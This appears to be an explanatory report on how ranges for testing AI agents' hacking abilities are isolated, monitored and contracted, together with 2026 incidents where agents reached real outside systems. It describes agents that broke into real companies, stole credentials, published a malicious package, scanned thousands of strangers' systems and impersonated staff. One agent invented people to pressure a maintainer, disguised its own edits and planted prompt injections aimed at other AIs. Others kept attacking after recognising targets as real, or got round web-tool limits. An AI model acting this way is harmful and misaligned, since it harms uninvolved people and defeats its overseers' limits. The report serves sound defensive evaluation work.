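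OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this testing as continuous. Teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet, get past security boundaries and communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. A system that contained one model may not contain a stronger one, so the operator should repeat the tests before a stronger model uses the range.

#### Keeping the agent on its targets

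A realistic name for an invented company in a range may already belong to somebody. Irregular normally checks for this, but one of its checks missed a little-known website. Irregular's engineers had given the model the simulated target's internal addresses as well as its name. The model used the addresses in most runs, but in a handful it went to the real site. Irregular now says it's necessary to recheck names before each run, because people register new domains all the time.

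The internet's naming system also reserves a few endings, such as ".test", under which nobody can register a name. Names with these endings are the safest choice, but a model may recognise one and conclude that nothing it does is real. Operators who want a more ordinary name can register one themselves.

Checking names isn't enough, because an agent can connect to systems outside the exercise. In another of Irregular's runs, a model moved on to a site whose name resembled the target's. The range therefore needs a list of permitted network addresses that software enforces on every connection. The range should also run its own name service that resolves only names in the exercise. Enforcement has to happen on a machine the agent can't control. If the orchestrator applies the list and the agent can change the orchestrator's files, the agent can bypass the list.

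Short-lived credentials limit the damage if these controls fail. Each credential should give access only to what the run needs, expire when the run ends and be easy to revoke sooner. On the ticket range, the coding agent's repository token could last an hour, the same as the time limit in the success condition. A copy of the token left in a log would then stop working when the hour was up.

#### Watching the run and stopping it

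Most security monitoring looks for signs of an attack, but almost all activity on a test range shows them. According to Irregular, existing tools flag most of the models' legitimate actions, while the incidents it found occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. A monitor that caught every such incident and wrongly flagged just 1% of ordinary runs would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one, and staff might soon stop reading the alerts carefully.

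It's easier to monitor where the agent's traffic goes than to judge an exploit by its content. An exploit aimed at a simulated server may look exactly like one aimed at a real server, but the addresses differ. Software can stop a run as soon as the agent tries to contact an address that isn't on the list of allowed addresses, and people can judge the ambiguous cases.

People can respond quickly if someone is on duty. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's unexpected internet access within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also ran its improved monitoring on a simulation of an earlier incident, and estimated that it would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the models broke into another company. The September case is better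 evidence, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in the earlier incident when it ran that test. An agent can do a lot in 18 minutes, so the automatic stop is still necessary.

The operator should rehearse the shutdown with a harmless run. Someone other than the engineer who built the range should carry it out, since that engineer may be asleep when a real shutdown is needed. That person should confirm that queued jobs and background programs have stopped, that the credentials no longer work and that the logs have survived, and record how long the shutdown took.

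### Protecting testers from the target

A tester's machine holds model keys, notes on clients' weaknesses and often access to other systems. The tester's agent reads material from a system that somebody else controls. If that person is hostile, or an intruder has already taken over the system, they can use it to attack the tester.

Pasquini and colleagues studied this risk in 12 popular open-source tools that use AI agents for security testing, and tried seven models. They assumed a weak attacker, who controlled only the target and knew nothing about the tester or the tool. To give the tools an advantage, they switched on any optional sandbox or safety rules, replaced default passwords and assumed that the testers wiped the worker after each job. They left the other settings at their defaults.

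The agents mistook misleading material on the target for a real opportunity to make progress, and ran the attacker's code on the tester's infrastructure. The attacker did not need to plant an explicit instruction. The paper calls the technique nearly deterministic, even with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how many of the tools had a reliable or likely route to each result.

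| What the attacker could do | Tools affected, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Run code where the agent works | 12 |
| Turn the agent against targets of the attacker's choice | 12 |
| Steal keys or other secrets | 11 |
| Keep some control after a reset | 11 |
| Take over the tester's own machine | 10 |

The tools tended to separate their parts weakly and give those parts more access than they needed, so an attacker who controlled the worker could usually get beyond it. Three had no sandbox, so the attacker was immediately on the tester's machine. STRIX protected its secrets, survived resets and kept the attacker off the tester's machine. That suggests existing designs can prevent much of the damage, although failing to find a reliable exploit doesn't prove none exists.

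Most of the researchers work at Cracken, which has released an open-source tool that uses similar deception to defend against AI attackers, so they have some interest in showing that the deception works. The sample also leaves out commercial products and tools that only review source code. The paper says none of the 12 had a person approving actions, but it also lists an optional approval step among RedAmon's features. A careful tester using that step might do better than the results suggest.

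Pasquini and colleagues propose an architecture designed on the assumption that the model will behave arbitrarily and maliciously. It limits what the model and the worker can reach, so its security does not depend on anyone solving prompt injection. For the software company, this would mean keeping model keys and client notes off the worker, preventing the worker from changing the orchestrator, and enforcing the target list somewhere that neither of them controls.

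The paper argues that this kind of containment also protects against accidents, since a confused agent can do the same things as a manipulated one. This is convincing as long as the containment covers outgoing traffic. If it protected only the tester, an attacker could turn all 12 agents, including STRIX, against other targets.

A test range can be dangerous even though its targets only simulate hostile behaviour, because it often contains deliberately vulnerable software that another user could take over and alter. Testers should therefore run their agents from machines that hold nothing valuable and treat anything the range returns as untrusted.

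### Should a range have internet access?

Real attackers use the internet to find tools, look up flaws and read about their victims, so a model tested without internet access may score lower than it would in a criminal's hands. The UK's AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access and switched off the model provider's filters to measure the models' maximum capability, and it notes that such settings have been common practice. OpenAI explains that the access let agents find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's.

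Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that testers should get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". An unrealistic test can underestimate what a model can do. The developer may then release the model with weak safeguards, which could harm far more people than a test might affect.

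The objection to connecting a test range to the live internet is that the people on the other end have not agreed to take part. Security companies have isolated their sandboxes for this reason for a generation, and several AI developers have recently moved towards isolation too. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that in October Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, and that it moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them. In November, OpenAI said that training frontier models without live internet access was the responsible approach for now. Its statement covers only training, so it may still allow live access in some evaluations.

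Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, told Insurance Journal that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not, and the damage is done". Past damage is a reason to improve the controls, but testers still need consent from anyone whose systems they could harm.

Lahav told Bloomberg that Irregular's isolation controls were not set up as intended because of human error and time pressure. The connections were therefore accidental, and the failures are weak evidence of how well a carefully controlled connection would work. But they do show a practical advantage of staying offline. Any outside traffic on an isolated range is a fault, so a simple program can detect it, which is much easier than separating permitted traffic from harmful traffic on a connected range.

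A common compromise is to let the agent read web pages but not change anything. This restriction is hard to enforce because a request for a page can submit a form or send data out. Anthropic found that some models had used link-shortening services to get around the limits of their web tools.

Operators can instead provide much of the internet's value by copying software packages, manuals, vulnerability databases and a selection of web pages onto the range. The agent loses live search and very recent material, but it can still look things up and choose its own tools.

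Testers can measure how much realism this sacrifices. They could have a model do harmless research tasks, such as finding the documentation for an old program, once with the copied material and once with a closely supervised connection. If the model does about as well with the copies, there is little reason to connect the range. If it does much worse, the testers can add the missing material or report the offline score as a probable underestimate.

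Offline testing should therefore be the default. A team that wants a live connection should have to explain what the copies can't provide, and should have a target list, an automatic stop and a person watching throughout. Some evaluations of the most capable models may meet that standard, but the ticket range would not, because its success condition doesn't require the wider internet.

### Contracts for faults in the range

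A customer who rents a range can't inspect most of it. Even if the test is correctly scoped, the testers are competent and the contract is well written, the range may have had an unintended connection. If the operator discovers it months later during someone else's test, the customer might never hear about it.

A commentary in SC Media in October 2026 proposed three contract terms to deal with this. The operator would keep a dated record of every run, containing:

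- the version of the environment or harness;
- the network-access policy that was actually in effect;
- the list or range of targets;
- the configuration of the model and its safeguards;
- whether the customer shared the environment with others;
- a reference to the stored evidence.

The second term would require the operator to notify customers of faults in the range. Contracts usually require notice only when something goes wrong in the customer's own test. This term would also require notice of a serious fault in any configuration or shared service that the customer's runs had used, even if someone else's test revealed it. The notice would list the affected runs, the control that failed, any contact with outside systems and any evidence still missing.

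Finally, customers could ask the operator to check and report whether any of their past runs used a faulty configuration. This is hard to arrange afterwards, because the operator may have deleted the logs or never recorded which runs used which version. Large AI developers can often get an answer through their relationship with the operator, but a small company probably needs a contractual right to one.

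These terms are reasonable and fairly easy to meet if the operator builds the record into the range from the start. The network policy needs the most care, because software that copies it from a settings file will record that the range was isolated even if the setting never took effect. The record should therefore include the result of the egress test from inside the range, which would have exposed the fault the same day.

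The contract should also define which faults are serious, since an operator protecting its reputation may otherwise count very few. A simple rule would require the operator to notify the customer whenever a run could have reached a system outside the target list, whether or not it did. The customer could then try to find and warn anyone its test may have affected. Those people have no contract with the operator and may not know that anything happened.

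## Tests in which AI agents acted on real systems

In 2026 several tests of AI agents affected people who had no part in them. Most of these tests measured how well agents could attack systems. The testers gave a model a simulated target, told it to break in, and switched off some of the safeguards that customers get. The AI developers and testing organisations had agreed to this, but they couldn't consent on behalf of the owners of the websites and accounts that the agents reached, who had not agreed.

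### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Containment failed in this case, whereas in the incidents Anthropic then found in its own tests, the models already had access to the internet.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, the model broke into an outside organisation's real systems. Four of the six runs reached the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

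All six runs were capture-the-flag challenges in test environments from Irregular. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Both relied on the environments being isolated, but neither had confirmed it. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the runs, would have helped expose the fault sooner.

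The most serious incident occurred in the scenario where Irregular's invented company had the same name as a real website. The model's task was to help a malicious employee reach the invented company's production database. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into it instead. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

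In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told new staff to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The model published a malicious package under that name, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which apparently treated packages from the registry as safe to install. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, although it had not known the company existed.

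An internal research model caused the remaining incident. When it couldn't reach its simulated target, it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets on the internet and used well-known techniques to break into one company's application.

### Signs that the targets were real

All three models came across evidence that they had left the simulation, and each responded differently.

| Model | Evidence in the run | Response |
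|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually recognised the company's systems as real | Continued the attack every time |
| Mythos 5 | Its reasoning noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack | Decided that it was in a simulation and never reconsidered |
| Internal research model | The system it had broken into was in a cloud account unconnected with the challenge | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

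Mythos 5 gave two reasons for concluding that its environment was staged. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it found the date, 2026, suspicious, although it was correct. A model's training data end some time before anyone uses it, so the real date can look wrong to it. Testers therefore shouldn't count on a model to notice from such details that it has reached the real world.

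The model also had to take unusual steps to publish the package. It needed an email address to open an account. To get one, it first tried to obtain a phone number, and it made several failed attempts to raise money to pay for the number. Anthropic says this fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

The model that stopped was the newest of the three, and Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but that it would need more tests to be confident. That caution is right because the models worked on different scenarios and saw different evidence. An unrelated cloud account is a stronger clue than an unfamiliar security certificate, so Mythos 5 might also have stopped if it had seen one. The research model stopped only after it had scanned thousands of strangers' systems and broken into one.

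### What the instructions said

Anthropic says its prompt did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. But Irregular says the model's instructions included the internal addresses of the simulated target, and that models attacked the real website without being instructed to.

Both statements can be true, because giving an agent the target's address doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere. Anthropic's statement also covers all three scenarios, while Irregular's covers only the one with the unlucky name. In that scenario Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, so it may have decided that the addresses were no use and that the name was more likely to lead it to the target.

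The companies differ mainly in emphasis. Irregular stresses that the models had the right addresses but went elsewhere, which makes their choice look stranger. Anthropic's account makes it look more natural by stressing that nothing in the prompt ruled it out. A professional tester would treat a list of addresses as the limit of the job, but only because rules of engagement normally say so, and nobody had given these models such a rule.

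### One fault behind four disclosures

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that, during Irregular's tests, models from two other customers, Meta and OpenAI, had also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations. OpenAI says its models, like Anthropic's, were told they had no internet access. One OpenAI model exploited the real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate that site.

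Google later disclosed its own case. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026) reports that a Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May by guessing some passwords and taking others from a public list. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the model thought the sites were part of the test and stopped in all three instances. It already had access by then, so stopping limited the harm but did not prevent the break-ins. Anthropic dates its own earliest incidents to April, although TechRadar suggests that Google's may have been the first.

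Irregular says these disclosures from four developers all describe the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single scenario. Anthropic, however, says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. The shared name explains the attacks on one website, but not the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. The open connection can explain all of them, so it makes more sense to treat that as the single fault and the name as something that made one scenario worse.

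Anthropic reported three victims, OpenAI one and Google three, but the total number is hard to establish. Models from several developers attacked the same website, so adding the figures would count it more than once. Irregular stresses that it has no evidence that any customer's systems were breached, but its customers are the AI developers, and the organisations harmed were outside that group.

ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic later disclosed another incident, in which an early version of Claude broke into outside systems during tests in January. Anthropic had already carried out a review but found the incident only in August, and disclosed it in September. Counts based on searching old transcripts are therefore best treated as minimums.

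### Deliberate internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected its agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs by seven models in a comparison of two simulated networks. AISI let the agents download tools and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent, running on Mythos 5, took most of them in a sustained effort. It tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. Finally, it planted instructions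 where it expected other AI systems to read them, which is indirect prompt injection, an attack that testers usually study with agents as the targets.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of one of the files opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

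GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, both in one run. According to OpenAI, the model used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside services. It also put a server containing exploit code on the public internet. The server did not work as intended, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

The other 17 actions came from Mythos 5, in what must have been nine of its 43 runs. It therefore took such actions in about 21% of its runs, compared with 3% of Sol's 35 runs and none of the 44 by the other five models. The runs weren't independent, so these rates are less informative than they look. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. A single agent's early decision could therefore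 have increased the count for several runs.

AISI names several factors that contributed:

- The agents pursued the goal persistently and tried routes that their operators had not intended.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules.
- Internet access was open, and AISI had not reconsidered that risk quickly enough as models improved.
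- No monitoring designed for the evaluation was watching the runs as they happened.
- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or to avoid deceiving people.

AISI points out that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt does not seem to be the full explanation. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, which made the stated scope clearer than in Anthropic's tests. But the prompt did not cover how the agents could use the internet, the most important part of the scope.

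### Agents on Epoch AI's website

In October 2026, tests run by the AI safety company Trajectory Labs reached Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs wanted to see whether agents would break rules when they faced an impossible task, not to measure hacking. The company asked them to find the official answers to nonexistent FrontierMath problems and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in safeguards active, but Epoch AI has not independently verified which model they used.

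On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's real website for administrators' passwords and confidential test logs. Epoch AI noticed and opened a "hotline" for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours they sent 487 messages, some under the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to an access point that Epoch AI had planted. Those numbers partly measure how the agents responded to bait, so they don't show how much traffic an unprepared website would have received. The agents also tried more than 200 times to reach the test logs and at least once to exploit the site's database.

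The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the site. On 23 October some agents got past the restrictions meant to keep them on the copy and reached the real site again. From 26 October Epoch AI took part in further experiments knowing that the agents would have internet access, and the agents made over 65,000 requests. The owner had agreed to these later experiments, unlike what happened on 20 and 23 October, although the agents behaved much as before.

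Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events and says that the agents accessed no private data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, Trajectory Labs acknowledges that it had no prior permission from Epoch AI and too few protections. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026). It now recommends strict isolation even for tests that have nothing to do with hacking, which is sensible because an ordinary request for information led to these attacks.

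### Comparing the cases

| | Anthropic's tests with Irregular | AISI's test | Trajectory Labs' tests before Epoch AI agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the outside contact | A connection that neither company knew was open | Deliberate internet access with too few limits | Internet access, then restrictions that failed |
| Stated scope | A simulation with no internet, and no limit on the search | Named networks in scope and some systems out of scope, but no rules for using the internet | An impossible request, with orders never to give up |
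| Detection | Anthropic's review, about three months after the earliest incidents | AISI's general security monitoring, three days after the evaluation began | Epoch AI, while the agents were active |
| Harm | Stolen credentials, access to real data, and malicious code on 15 systems | Attempts to deceive real people, with no resulting harm found | Attempted break-ins and impersonation, with no private data accessed |
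| Notification | Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organisations three days after finding the incidents | AISI told GitHub before publishing, and told OpenAI six days after detection | Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI the next morning |

The people whose systems the agents reached did not reliably notice. Epoch AI noticed quickly, but the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had seen nothing. Once AISI's team had an alert, it ended every run within an hour. Data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, had triggered that alert, so an agent that used an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

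The frequencies aren't comparable either. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. AISI counted anything out of scope, including opening an account, whereas Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real organisations. All of AISI's agents also had permission to use the internet and a hard task to solve, while Anthropic's total covered many kinds of evaluation.

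Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures*, a legal commentary on the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, warns that treating them as one problem will lead to the wrong fixes. The table supports this. A simple check for outgoing traffic would have exposed the fault at Irregular, but at AISI it would only have confirmed that the connection worked as planned.

### Faulty set-up or model behaviour?

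Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a mismatch between a model's behaviour and what people intend). Anthropic stands to benefit from this interpretation, but good evidence supports it. Models from four developers went wrong in the same company's tests, which suggests a problem with the tests. Models from at least two of the developers were falsely told they had no internet access. A model told this has some reason to treat any system it can reach as part of the exercise.

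A false belief does not explain every case. Anthropic says that when a model recognised a system as real, it carried on because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 reasoning that way in only two of its four runs. In the other two, the model also recognised that the system was real and continued, and Anthropic gives no separate explanation.

AISI's case is harder to blame on set-up alone, because nobody told those agents that they had no internet access. Anthropic thinks a prompt that stated the scope clearly would probably have kept Claude off the internet in its own tests, but AISI's prompt did name systems in and out of scope, and Mythos 5 still went after strangers. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic later reviewed AISI's case and found Mythos 5 very hard to turn away from the attack, even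 after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. This is the strongest evidence for the behavioural explanation, and it comes from the company with the most reason to play it down. Anthropic also says its newer models are less likely to act this way.

The two explanations partly address different questions. An open connection explains how an agent could reach outsiders, but Irregular's models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, so something else must explain why they left it in a few. The set-up matters more for prevention, because reliable isolation would have protected the outsiders regardless of the models' beliefs or goals. But a company that gives an agent internet access for its daily work can't rely on isolation, and needs to know how the model behaves when it gets stuck.

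How much each factor contributed is unclear because several were present at once. AISI's agents had a hard task, no filters, an open connection and sometimes a faulty prompt. Trajectory Labs combined an impossible task with constant encouragement to continue. AISI also can't yet say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. A model's written reasoning gives some indication, but it may be incomplete or wrong.

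Testers could separate some of these factors by running one model many times in an isolated range with simulated bystanders, changing one condition each time. They could tell the model the truth about its connection, state the limits explicitly, or replace an impossible task with a possible one. A simulation can't fully show what a model would do to people it recognises as real, because the model may infer that the bystanders are simulated. Testing this would require a real target whose owner has agreed beforehand, as Epoch AI did on 26 October.
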